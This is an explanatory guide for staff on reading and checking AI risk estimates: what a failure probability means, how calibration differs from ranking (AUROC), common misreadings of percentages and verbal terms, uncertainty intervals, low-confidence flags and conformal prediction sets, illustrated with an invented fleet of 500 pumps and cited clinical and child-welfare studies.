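# Reading, checking and acting on AI risk estimates: probability and calibration for staff

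## What an AI risk estimate is and what staff are asked to do with it

An AI risk estimate is a probability, produced by an AI system, that a defined bad event will happen within a defined time, such as a pump failing in the next 30 days or a borrower defaulting within a year. The term does not refer to dangers from AI itself. Maintenance planners, nurses, child-welfare caseworkers and loan officers receive these estimates at work and must use them to decide whether to send a crew, call a doctor, open an investigation or refuse a loan.

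### What appears on the screen

The simplest form of AI risk estimate is a percentage. *Using predictive model output data*, a help page for IBM's maintenance software, describes a display that shows the probability that a machine will fail within a set period, such as 30 days, the change in that probability since the last assessment, and the average for all machines in the group.

A risk score ranks cases from lower to higher risk on a scale the developer chose, and it can look like a percentage without being one. The Epic Deterioration Index, from the health-records company Epic Systems, scores hospital inpatients from 0 to 100 for their risk of an unplanned move to intensive care or death on the ward. A nurse could easily mistake a score of 60 for a 60% chance of one of these events. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel,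 Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists one hospital study with an alert cut-off of 60 in which only 16% of alerts came before a deterioration.

Some staff see a risk estimate as a score on a coloured bar. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners take reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes a score from 1 to 20 on a bar that runs from green to red. Screeners saw the bar for 72% of referrals. For another 24%, those with a score above 17 and a child of 16 or younger, the screen showed the words "High-Risk Protocol" instead, and the county investigated unless a supervisor overrode the default in writing. The remaining 4% came with a recommendation not to investigate.

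Other staff get only an alert. The City of Raleigh has a system that uses sewer flow meters and level monitors to detect early signs of a blockage and warn crews before an overflow. Any of these forms can also carry a low-confidence flag, which means the system's output for that case is less reliable than usual, perhaps because a sensor has stopped sending data.

An alert reflects a decision somebody has already made about when a risk is high enough to warrant a warning. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts failures among the graphics processors in a ByteDance computing cluster. The model computes the probability that a given fault will occur within the next six hours. The system sends a warning only when enough of the latest probabilities exceed a threshold, then holds back repeat warnings about the same device for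 a while. In live use, ByteDance tuned the alerts to be right as often as possible, because each false alert leads to a workload migration, diagnostics and a manual inspection. Operators who receive the warnings are therefore working with a trade-off between false alerts and missed faults, even if nobody has explained it to them.

### From past cases to a number for a new one

The Allegheny tool shows how a model arrives at its number. Vaithianathan and colleagues started with 82,211 records of children named in referrals between 2010 and 2014, and kept the 45,801 from referrals the county had investigated. For each record they had 451 pieces of information, such as the allegation, the family's earlier contact with child welfare, and jail and probation records. They also knew whether the child had gone into care outside the home within two years.

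They then split the records and used software on 70% of them to search for a set of weights, one per item of information, that would make the weighted total high for children who later went into care and low for the rest. Their method, LASSO, drops items that add little, and it kept 126 of the 451. When a new call comes in, the computer looks up the same 126 items, multiplies each by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The tool then turns the probability into a rank. A child who scores 20 is among the 5% of referrals with the highest predicted probability, but the score doesn't give the probability itself.

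The other 30% of the records played no part in setting the weights, so they could be used to test the tool. But in the tool's first version, some siblings had records in both groups. The test therefore included families whose data had already been used to set the weights, and the published accuracy was too high.

Many newer systems replace the weighted sum with something more complex, such as the collections of decision trees in ByteDance's system. The procedure is otherwise much the same, and the result is always a summary of what happened in past cases whose recorded information resembled this one's.

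The model therefore predicts the event recorded in its data, which may differ from the event staff have in mind. Allegheny County's public description, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, presents the score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. But the 2019 version was trained to predict court-ordered removal, which is an action by officials rather than the harm itself. Vaithianathan and colleagues compared the scores with hospital records to see whether they also track harm. The odds of a later hospital visit for injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk referral as after other referrals (1.41 times for Black children, 1.89 for others). So the score does track harm to some degree, but less closely for Black children.

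### Five hundred pumps

An invented water utility has 500 pumps. Each month, a model estimates the probability that each pump will fail within 30 days if nobody intervenes. About 20 pumps fail in a month, so the base rate, meaning how often the event happens among all cases before anyone looks at an estimate, is about 4%. *Robust Baselines and Probability Calibration for TPM-Oriented Predictive Maintenance* (Dale Luche, Goussain and de Freitas, 2026) compares prediction methods on synthetic machine data with a similar failure rate, 3.48%.

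The invented model raises an alert for any pump at 15% or more. A typical month looks like this:

| | Failed | Kept running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| No alert | 6 | 454 | 460 |
| Total | 20 | 480 | 500 |

The positive predictive value is the share of alerts followed by the event, here 14 of 40, or 35%. Sensitivity is the share of events preceded by an alert, here 14 of 20, or 70%. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy pumps that drew an alert, here 26 of 480, or 5.4%.

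A supplier can truthfully advertise a false-alarm rate of 5.4% even though 65% of the alerts that reach the crew are false. Both percentages come from the same 26 pumps, but the first is a share of all the healthy pumps and the second is a share of the alerts. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The model classifies 468 of the 500 pumps correctly, or 93.6%. A rule of never alerting would catch nothing, yet it would be right about 480 of the pumps, or 96%.

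Positive predictive value also depends heavily on the base rate. If the utility installs the same model on 500 newer pumps, of which only 5 fail in a month, and the sensitivity and false-alarm rate stay the same, the model will catch 3 or 4 failures and raise about 27 false alarms. Only roughly 12% of its alerts will be right, and crews would probably conclude that the model had broken. Base rates can differ this much within a single hospital. In the University of Michigan studies that Patel and colleagues include, 20.6% of COVID patients deteriorated, compared with 4.2% of other inpatients.

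For a given model and set of cases, raising the alert cut-off usually increases positive predictive value but lowers sensitivity. One of the studies in the same review tried two cut-offs for the Epic index. At 41, alerts preceded 50% of deteriorations and 6% of alerts were right. At 54, alerts preceded only 24% of deteriorations, but 14% of alerts were right. Staff therefore need both figures. Sun and colleagues report that 80% of ByteDance's live alerts for one type of memory fault proved right, but they give no live sensitivity, so an operator can't tell how many of these faults will occur without an alert. In their earlier test on past data, before ByteDance tuned the system for fewer false alerts, 61% of the warnings for that fault were right and 42% of the faults had a warning.

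### Ranking well and stating the right probability

None of these counts shows whether the model's probabilities are correct. Calibration is the agreement between those probabilities and how often the event happens. For example, 10 in every 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10% should have the event (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019, *Calibration*).

Discrimination is a separate property. It is how well the system ranks cases that will have the event above those that will not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For pumps, AUROC is the chance that the system gave a higher number to a randomly chosen pump that failed than to a randomly chosen pump that kept running. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

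A system can be perfect on one property and hopeless on the other. Here are ten invented pumps, two of which fail, and the probabilities from two systems:

| Pumps | Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Failed | 90% each | 20% each |
| 8 | Kept running | 50% each | 20% each |

System A ranks the pumps perfectly. In all 16 pairings of a failed pump with a running one, the failed pump has the higher probability, so the AUROC is 1. But A's probabilities add up to 5.8 expected failures, and only 2 pumps failed. None of the eight pumps at 50% failed. If 50% had been right and the pumps fail independently, the chance of that would have been 1 in 256.

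System B is the reverse case. It gave every pump a 20% risk of failure, and two in ten failed, so its estimates matched the overall failure rate exactly. But because every pump got the same estimate, its AUROC is 0.5 and it doesn't help a planner choose which pump to visit.

AUROC cannot detect A's fault, because it depends only on the order of the numbers. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors can use it to choose between conservative and more extensive surgery. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, but even a woman who almost certainly had cancer would then fall below any sensible threshold for more extensive surgery. The real model has a milder version of this problem. Among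 894 women, its AUROC was a very good 0.91, but its probabilities implied about 353 malignant tumours when there were actually 434.

Errors of this kind change who gets treated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues compare two models of ten-year heart risk tested on 2 million British patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the other model overstated risk and selected 206. A buyer who compared only AUROCs would have picked the model that overstated risk, because its AUROC was slightly higher.

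Calibration matters more for some tasks than for others. If the utility can make exactly 40 pump visits a month, the planner only needs to find the 40 riskiest pumps, and a good ranking is enough for that even if every percentage is wrong. But to decide whether a particular pump is worth a visit, the planner needs the percentage itself to be right. Wu, Cai and Li (2026) make the same point in *From explainability to clinical actionability* about thyroid nodules, where the decision to take a biopsy depends on whether a calibrated risk crosses a threshold.

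Published evaluations assess ranking more often than calibration. Dale Luche and colleagues observe this in studies of predictive maintenance, and Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues cite several reviews with the same finding in medicine. AUROC measures ranking, so a good AUROC in a sales document is no evidence either way about whether the percentages are accurate.

### What the utility does with its model

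For the first year, the invented utility runs a silent trial. The software records its predictions every month, but planners and crews do not see them. Crews maintain the pumps as usual, so the outcomes give a fair test of the predictions. If crews had repaired every pump with an alert, they would have prevented many of the 14 failures, and a good model would have looked like a bad one. This problem is well known from hospital sepsis alerts. Over the twelve months, the utility records 6,000 predictions and about 240 failures.

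The planners start to receive the list in month thirteen, and they have three tasks, in order. First, they have to read the number, which means knowing what event, period and set of pumps a figure such as 22% refers to. Second, they have to check the probabilities against the year of recorded outcomes, which they can't do until they know what event is being predicted. Third, they have to decide when to act. Somebody set the alert at 15%, but the right threshold depends on what a visit and a failure cost. Even a carefully costed threshold will send crews to the wrong pumps if the probabilities are off.

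## What a statement such as "85% probability of failure" means

Suppose the planners at the invented utility open their first list in month thirteen and find "85% probability of failure" beside one pump. To use the figure, they need four facts:

- The event. A failure could mean a pump that stops, a pump that loses pressure, or any pump that needs an unplanned repair.
- The period, which for this fleet is 30 days.
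- The cases over which the 85% should hold, known as the reference class. Here they are all the pumps to which the model gives that figure.
- The action the figure assumes. Here the assumption is that nobody works on the pump in the meantime.

These facts let staff read the statement as a frequency. Of every 100 pumps that get this figure and that crews leave alone, about 85 will fail within 30 days and about 15 will not.

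An 85% probability of failure can describe an emergency or a routine case, depending on the period it covers. If a pump's risk is steady through the year, an 85% chance of failure within twelve months is only about a 14% chance within the next 30 days, which is too low to trigger the utility's alert. The definition of the event can matter as much. A station with three pumps, each with a 20% chance of failure, has a 49% chance of losing at least one if they fail independently, so a planner needs to know whether a figure refers to a single pump or the station.

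Readers can easily miss the action that an estimate assumes. The model behind the Allegheny Family Screening Tool was trained only on referrals that the county had investigated. Its score is therefore based on the probability of a court-ordered removal after an investigation, but the screener who sees the score is still deciding whether to open one. Without an investigation, removal is presumably less likely, whatever is happening to the child.

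About 15 in every 100 pumps given an 85% probability of failure should survive. If none ever did, the estimate should have been closer to 100%. So if a crew leaves one such pump alone and finds it running a month later, that is only weak evidence that the model was wrong. A pump would survive 15% of the time if the true failure rate were 85%, and 50% of the time if it were 50%. Five or more survivors among ten such pumps would be stronger evidence, because that would happen only about once in 100 tries if 85% were right and the pumps failed independently.

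### The 30% chance of rain

When a forecast leaves out the reference class, readers supply their own. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in public places in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. They offered three readings: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. Participants chose the most and least appropriate readings, then explained the forecast in their own words.

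The reading about days is the standard one. When the weather is like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 out of 10 cases. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose this reading, compared with between a fifth and a third of people in the European cities. The Europeans preferred "30% of the time", and most often picked the correct reading as the worst of the three. A few people in New York and Berlin thought that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain. Some in Amsterdam thought the number measured how much rain would fall.

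Someone who makes these mistakes, and reads a 30% chance of rain as rain for 30% of the time or in 30% of the region, thinks that rain is certain. People who had spent a larger share of their lives with probabilistic forecasts were only slightly more likely to choose the correct reading (the correlation was 0.2).

Some of the confusion may have come from the survey's awkward wording of the correct answer, "30% of the days like tomorrow". *Not as gloomy as we thought*, a paper accepted for publication in 2018, reports that 92 Americans rated this phrase harder to understand and imagine than any of the wrong answers. With a new phrase about 30% of "the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts", 67% of those who picked a listed answer got it right, compared with 53% in an earlier survey that used the old phrase. The real improvement may be smaller, because 29% of people in the paper's own pilot study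 took the new phrase to refer to a share of forecasters, so some of those who chose it probably had the wrong idea. A separate question avoided this problem by asking more directly what the forecast implied, and 73% understood that it might not rain at all, while about a quarter still thought rain was certain.

The different readings also had little effect on when people would take an umbrella. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked what chance of rain would lead people to carry one on an hour's errand. The average was 56% among people who chose the correct reading, 54% among those who chose time and 51% among those who chose region. The consequences could be much more serious for a planner who believes that a failure is certain and that only its timing is in doubt.

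Researchers disagree about which missing fact causes the misunderstanding. In an earlier study of 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, Murphy and colleagues (1980) blamed the definition of the event, because many participants confused rain at one particular point with rain anywhere in the forecast area. Gigerenzer and colleagues blamed the unstated reference class and proposed adding a sentence to explain it. A sensible display would state both the event and the reference class, but that might not be enough. According to *Not as gloomy as we thought*, studies of new formats and explanations had produced slight improvements at best.

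### Percentages or counts

Many guides to risk communication recommend using counts, as the frequency version of the 85% statement does. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 article about bone fractures, states that people consistently find "X out of 100 people like you" easier to understand than a percentage. The research supports a narrower claim, that counts help people combine several numbers. There is no clear evidence that they help people understand a single number.

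Take the share of the utility's alerts that are right. A planner who has only the base rate (4%), the sensitivity (70%) and the false-alarm rate (5.4%) needs Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to work it out:

(0.70 × 0.04) / (0.70 × 0.04 + 0.054 × 0.96) = 35%

With the counts from the utility's typical month, the planner only has to divide the 14 correct alerts by the total of 40 alerts. Psychologists call counts like these, all drawn from one group of cases, natural frequencies.

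*When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) pooled 90 comparisons from 30 papers and found that people solve Bayesian reasoning problems better with natural frequencies than with probabilities. In the full meta-analysis, published in 2017, the share of correct answers rose from 4% with probabilities to 24% with natural frequencies, according to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018). Some groups do better, such as the medical students in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, whose share of correct answers rose from 7% to 45%.

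That is a large improvement, but three-quarters of people in the meta-analysis still got the answer wrong. Weber and colleagues found that many people converted the counts back into probabilities, which made the calculation harder again. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) tested 342 college students and found that counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers.

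Wording may matter as much as format. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, ran seven experiments with 4,909 adults. Natural frequencies helped people more than probabilities only when the researchers also improved the text, for instance by replacing "12 of every 15 such women" with a phrase that named both groups of women in full. They also cite a study of a screening test for Down syndrome in which no midwife answered correctly, even with natural frequencies. A utility would do better to work out the answer itself and print "14 of last month's 40 alerts were right" than to give planners the figures behind it in either format.

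The evidence is mixed on whether a single probability is better written as a percentage, such as 85%, or as a rate, such as "85 in 100". *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 99 articles on how patients and other lay readers handle single probabilities. One strong study found percentages easier to pick out of a table than rates. Two weaker studies contradicted each other, and a third found no difference. The review found stronger evidence for keeping the denominator constant when readers have to do arithmetic, so "85 in 100" and "4 in 100" make a better pair than "17 in 20" and "1 in 25".

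The frequency sentence probably helps mainly because its author has to name the group. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a 2013 guide for people who write decision aids for patients, treats "every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" and the same sentence with "10%" in place of "10 in 100" as equally acceptable. It advises against "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%", which leaves out whose chance it is.

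### What the 85% is not

People misread failure probabilities in some of the same ways they misread rain forecasts. A planner may take 85% as a measure of how bad the failure will be, as some people in Amsterdam took 30% as an amount of rain. But a pump with an 85% probability of failure may need only a new seal, while one at 10% could flood a treatment works. Or the planner may think that 85% of some part has worn away. Wear can raise the risk of failure, but a bearing that has used 85% of its expected life may still be very unlikely to fail this month.

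Another mistake is to take 85% as the model's overall accuracy. The invented model's accuracy is 93.6%, which is the share of all pumps it classifies correctly. The 85% is its estimate of the risk for one pump, and the model could give the neighbouring pump 2%.

People also round a high probability up to certainty. An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer and colleagues that when forecasters supply percentages, journalists turn them into "it will rain or it will not rain". Staff at the utility who did the same would read 85% as "this pump will fail". Sending a crew may well be the right decision, but the crew should expect that about 15 in 100 such pumps would have lasted the month anyway.

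Some AI systems display a score that is not a probability. The Epic Deterioration Index, which runs from 0 to 100, is one example. A score from 0 to 1 is even easier to mistake for a probability. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* (Pacholec, Flatland and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary system that examines images of dogs' cells for signs of large-cell lymphoma, a cancer, and gives an output of 0.8. A vet is justified in reading this as an 80% chance of lymphoma only if somebody has calibrated the system's outputs against real diagnoses. Otherwise, 0.8 means only that the image is fairly near the lymphoma end of the system's scale.

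Some systems give a label and their confidence in that label, such as "no fault, 90%". A planner skimming a list for high numbers could misread this as a 90% chance of a fault. If the confidence is calibrated and the only possible labels are "fault" and "no fault", the chance of a fault is 10%. Sorting the list by confidence would put a pump marked "no fault, 90%" above one marked "fault, 60%", although the second pump is six times as likely to have a fault.

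The opposite mistake is to see "no fault" and ignore the probability. The label only means that a fault is less likely than not, which is true of nearly every pump the utility owns. If "fault" here means a failure within 30 days, a 10% risk is two and a half times the fleet's base rate of 4%.

### Likely, rare and almost none

Replacing the number with a word such as "likely" leaves the reader to guess the probability. Official scales also differ. The standard for American intelligence analysts sets "likely" at 55–80%, according to *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a 2021 analysis of how people read such terms. On that scale, 85% is too high to be called "likely". Gigerenzer and colleagues record that in 2002 the Dutch weather service's website described a 70–90% chance as "a fair chance" and a 10–30% chance as "almost none". The Dutch scale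 would describe a pump's 22% risk of failure as "almost none", even though that risk is more than five times the fleet average and high enough to trigger an alert.

Readers can greatly misjudge the probability that a word is meant to convey. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 120 patients taking statins, which lower cholesterol. Patients who read that a side effect was "common" put its probability at 34.2% on average, while those who saw the equivalent number put it at 8.1%. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, a 2020 experiment, also found that words alone led to higher and less accurate estimates than words with numbers, especially when the true probability was low.

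Both studies concern side effects of medical treatment, and a maintenance crew that has used the same terms for years may agree on what they mean better than patients do. Still, words misled people most when probabilities were low, as they are for most of the utility's pumps. An engineer might reasonably call a 15% risk "high" because it is almost four times the average, but a colleague could take "high" to mean that the pump will probably fail. Printing the number beside the word removes that ambiguity.

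### Why one pump can have several probabilities

If the utility had happened to collect different past cases, the same method would have produced a different model and a different figure. The 85% is therefore not a fixed property of the pump, even if it is well calibrated.

In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) measured how different the figures could be. They simulated a population in which they knew everyone's true risk, drew a random sample of 100 people, and built a model from it with LASSO, the method behind the Allegheny tool. They repeated this process 1,000 times. One person with a true risk of about 50% received estimates ranging from 14% to 85%, solely because the models were built from different samples. With 5,000 people per sample, the estimates mostly stayed within about 10 percentage points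 of the true risk.

A good calibration result doesn't rule this problem out, because estimates that are too high for some people and too low for others can cancel out across a group. Riley and Collins calculated that a model in their example needs data from at least 385 people to estimate the population's average risk to within 5 percentage points. With that many people, the models' calibration was fairly stable, but their estimates for individuals still varied a great deal.

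More data reduces this kind of uncertainty, but the estimate also depends on which information developers use and how they build the model. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained 59,400 models to diagnose ovarian cancer and applied them all to the same 100 patients. The models differed in sample size, modelling choices, and where and how the data had been collected. Larger samples greatly reduced the disagreement due to sample size, but the disagreement due to modelling choices and data collection remained large, even among models that performed well across the whole population.

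*The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) collects similar cases in which models that doctors could choose from gave different estimates. In one study, two sets of breast cancer risk estimates for 491 women with a family history of the disease had a correlation of only 0.55. The researchers concluded that the best option might be to show women both estimates. The paper connects these differences to the reference class problem, which arises because every person belongs to many groups with different rates.

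The same thing can happen at the utility. Suppose one model knows only the age and make of each pump. It gives 85% to 100 pumps, and 85 of them fail, so the model is perfectly calibrated for this group. Now suppose a second model also has vibration readings:

| Pumps given 85% by the first model | Number | Failed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibrating heavily | 75 | 73 | 97% |
| Running smoothly | 25 | 12 | 48% |
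| All | 100 | 85 | 85% |

A smoothly running pump in this group has an 85% risk according to the first model and a 48% risk according to the second. Each figure is right for the group it describes. The second is more useful to a planner because it uses more information about the pump, but it is based on only 25 past cases. Adding more details would make the groups smaller, until the model had almost no cases from which to estimate a rate.

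Some systems show part of this uncertainty. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of CRASH, a tool for patients with traumatic brain injury. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, CRASH estimates a 59% chance of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% uncertainty interval of 47.7% to 69.3%. Every value in that range is a high risk, so the interval hardly changes the conclusion. The paper notes that an interval from 8.1% to 89.1% would raise doubts about whether the model could inform a decision at all.

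They recommend that developers of such models report this uncertainty, although other researchers argue against it and most tools leave it out. They don't think doctors should present it to every patient, since a single probability is already hard to explain. Such an interval covers only the uncertainty from the sample. It leaves out the modelling choices and differences between settings that mattered so much in the ovarian cancer experiment, so the real uncertainty is usually greater.

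The single figure is still the best guess, and staff usually have to act on it. The interval is most useful when the figure is close to the level at which they would act. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5%. The model's equation gives him a risk of 5.1%, but averaging over the plausible versions of the model gives 4.7%, which reverses the decision. At the utility, a pump at 16% and a pump at 14% fall on opposite sides of the alert cut-off, but the model is probably not precise enough to show which is more likely to fail. A new vibration reading from each pump would better show which one needs a crew.

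## What a low-confidence flag means

A low-confidence flag means the estimate may be unreliable. It doesn't show whether the risk is high or low. Suppose two of the invented utility's pumps each show a 2% probability of failure, but one has a flag because its vibration sensor stopped sending data last week. The 2% estimate is a good reason not to send anyone to the unflagged pump, but the planner doesn't really know the risk for the flagged one.

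It helps if a system reports probability and certainty separately. In a Dutch study of breast screening by Verboom and colleagues, an AI system gave each mammogram a probability of cancer and a measure of how certain that reading was. The medical news site AJMC quotes their suggestion that the AI could read a mammogram alone when the probability was low and the certainty was high. Radiologists would read the rest, including those with a low but uncertain probability.

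Some systems have no flag at all. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, quote a radiologist's complaint that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". Staff should find out whether their system can raise a flag before they take comfort from not seeing one. (A chatbot's hedging phrases are a separate problem.)

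### What raises the flag

The simplest kind of flag marks probabilities close to the cut-off. The utility, which sets its alert at 15%, could flag every pump with an estimate between 12% and 18%. These estimates may be as accurate as any others, but a small error could change the decision. The planner only needs to look at the case, for example by checking when a crew last serviced the pump.

A flag can also mean that the case is unlike those in the training data. *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* (Van Daalen, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that classifies tumours of the thymus, a gland in the chest, as low-risk or high-risk. The model uses two measurements from a CT scan, roughly the tumour's roundness and brightness, so each of the 100 patients in the training data is a point on a graph. For a new patient, the software measures the distance *D* to known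 patients with the predicted label and the distance *a* to the nearest patient with the other label. The uncertainty score is *D* × *D*/*a*. It is 0 if the training data include an identical patient with the predicted label, and it rises as the new patient gets further from that group or closer to the other one.

Van Daalen and colleagues suggest treating a high score like any other difficult case, by asking a colleague, ordering a biopsy or, if the disease is slow, waiting. At the utility, a high score might come from a newly bought make of pump, and the planner should ask an engineer who knows it. But the score can miss unusual cases. The paper describes a hypothetical patient who is far from everyone in the training data but still gets an acceptable score, because one group is much closer to the patient than the other.

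Missing or faulty input is often easier to detect, because software can check the data before the model uses them. It might flag a pump if a sensor has sent nothing for 24 hours or reports an impossible temperature. The right response is to repair the sensor and judge the pump by other means until the sensor works. Without such a check, a system can fill the gap with an average value and produce a normal-looking percentage, so the planner may never notice the problem. Readings that are wrong but plausible are harder to catch. Van Daalen and colleagues give the example of a patient's weight from an uncalibrated scale.

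Disagreement between models is another warning sign. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, trained five models to outline infected areas on spinal MRI scans. They ran each model 30 times per scan, randomly switching off parts of it each time, which gave 150 versions of the outline. Areas where the versions differed got a high uncertainty score. A sensible response to a high score is a second reading, ideally by someone who hasn't seen the AI's outline.

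Models trained on the same data can make the same mistake, so agreement between them offers only limited reassurance. Borden, Graham‐Knight and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction* that if a model is poorly calibrated, uncertainty estimates of this kind will be poorly calibrated too.

A system may raise a low-confidence flag because its interval is very wide or because several answers remain possible. If a pump could have either a worn bearing or a leaking seal, the planner should send a specialist who can tell the two apart.

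### Two pumps at 50%

A 50% probability can rest on a great deal of evidence or on almost none. Here are two more invented pumps:

| | Similar pumps in past data | Failed | Estimate | 95% uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump A | 400 | 200 | 50% | 45% to 55% |
| Pump B | 4 | 2 | 50% | 15% to 85% |

Pump A's 50% is well supported. One more failure among similar pumps would barely change the estimate, while for pump B it would raise the estimate to 60%. Researchers call the unpredictability that remains for pump A aleatoric uncertainty, meaning it comes from chance. Pump B also has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge.

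More records of the same kind won't help with pump A, so the planner can go straight to weighing the cost of a visit against the cost of a failure. For pump B, the planner should first look for more information, if it is cheap enough to get.

Sometimes 50% just means the model has no information about a particular pump. In that case, it should start from the fleet's base rate of 4%. If it shows 50% because there are two possible outcomes, it overstates the risk about twelvefold.

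Staff often can't tell which kind of uncertainty they are seeing. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, a review of how medical AI moves from research into practice, reports that most clinical systems combine both kinds in a single confidence score. It warns that clinicians can then mistake a gap in the model's knowledge for a medically difficult case. The score that Duan and colleagues used has this limitation. It is highest when the average of the 150 probabilities is 50%, whether every run gave 50% or half the runs gave 0% and the other half 100%.

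### When the system lists several answers

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a list of possible answers, called a prediction set. The list gets longer when the model is less certain. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains the most common version. Suppose the utility has a second model that uses vibration data to identify which of four parts is failing: the bearing, seal, impeller or motor. The utility wants its lists to include the right part 90% of the time.

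1. The utility sets aside 99 past repairs that played no part in training the model. In each one, a mechanic found the faulty part.
2. For each repair, it takes the probability that the model gave to the right part and subtracts it from 1. If the model gave the right part 70%, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the model gave the right answer a low probability.
3. It sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and picks the 90th, because 90% of 99 + 1 is 90. Say this score is 0.80.
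4. For a new pump, it lists every part whose score would be 0.80 or less, which means every part with a probability of at least 20%.

If the model gives a new pump a 92% probability of a bearing fault, the list contains only the bearing. If it gives 55% to the bearing, 30% to the seal, 10% to the impeller and 5% to the motor, the list contains the bearing and the seal. The utility could flag every pump with more than one part on its list.

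The method works because the new repair's score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, provided the repair comes from the same mix of cases as the 99 old ones. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 90. This holds however poor the model is, although a poor model will produce longer lists.

The guarantee applies only to the average over all cases. Suppose 900 of the next 1,000 repairs involve common pumps and 100 involve an old design. The lists could include the right part for 855 of the common pumps (95%) and only 45 of the old ones (45%), and the overall rate would still be 90%. The guarantee is also for an average over possible sets of calibration cases. With any one set of 99 calibration repairs, the true rate could easily be 87% or 93%.

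The 90% guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. Statisticians call the exact condition exchangeability, which means the order of the cases carries no information. If the utility buys a different make of pump or changes its maintenance routine, the old scores may no longer be a reliable guide, and the guarantee no longer applies.

The guarantee describes how often the lists are right across all cases, not the probability that a particular list is right. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains a set containing diseases B and D, at the 95% level, as meaning that the patient has one of the two "with 95% probability", but Hullman and colleagues warn against this reading. It fails for the utility's lists because a list of all four parts always includes the right one. If 90% of all lists are right, the shorter ones must therefore be right less than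 90% of the time on average.

The list also doesn't show which answer is most likely. Hullman and colleagues describe some people who made their own judgement before checking whether it was on the list, and others who used the list to narrow their options. A planner choosing which spare part to load on the van would do better with the probabilities as well, if they are calibrated.

### Testing whether a flag works

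Staff can test a flag by comparing error rates with and without it. Suppose a system classifies 1,000 images and gets 100 wrong. It flags 200 images, including 60 of those it got wrong. The error rate is 30% for flagged images (60 of 200) and 5% for unflagged images (40 of 800). Errors are therefore more common among flagged images, but most flagged answers are still right and some unflagged answers are wrong.

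This flag is useful all the same. If the system had flagged 200 images at random, they would have contained only about 20 errors. The system can also flag more or fewer images by changing its cut-off:

| Images flagged | Errors among them | Flagged outputs that are right | Errors left unflagged | Unflagged outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 100 | 10% |
| 50 | 25 | 50% | 75 | 7.9% |
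| 200 | 60 | 70% | 40 | 5% |
| 400 | 80 | 80% | 20 | 3.3% |

Flagging 400 cases instead of 200 doubles the review work and catches only 20 more errors. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a missed error is and how much time the reviewers have. Researchers plot this trade-off as a risk–coverage curve, which shows the error rate among the cases the system handles alone as their share of all cases grows.

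The table counts an error as caught once the system flags it, but a reviewer still has to correct it. Suppose reviewers of the 200 flagged images correct 45 of the 60 errors and change 10 right answers to wrong ones. The total then falls from 100 errors to 65, rather than 40. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, recommends evaluating the system and its human reviewers together for this reason.

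Duan and colleagues tested their flag on 50 patients from two hospitals that had supplied no training data. They counted an outline as unreliable if it overlapped too little with a radiologist's. The flag caught 84% of the unreliable outlines, and 71% of flagged outlines were unreliable. About 10% of unflagged outlines were unreliable too, though with so few patients the true figure could be anywhere from 4% to 27%. The researchers suggest that unflagged scans could go straight to automated measurement, which would let these unreliable outlines through.

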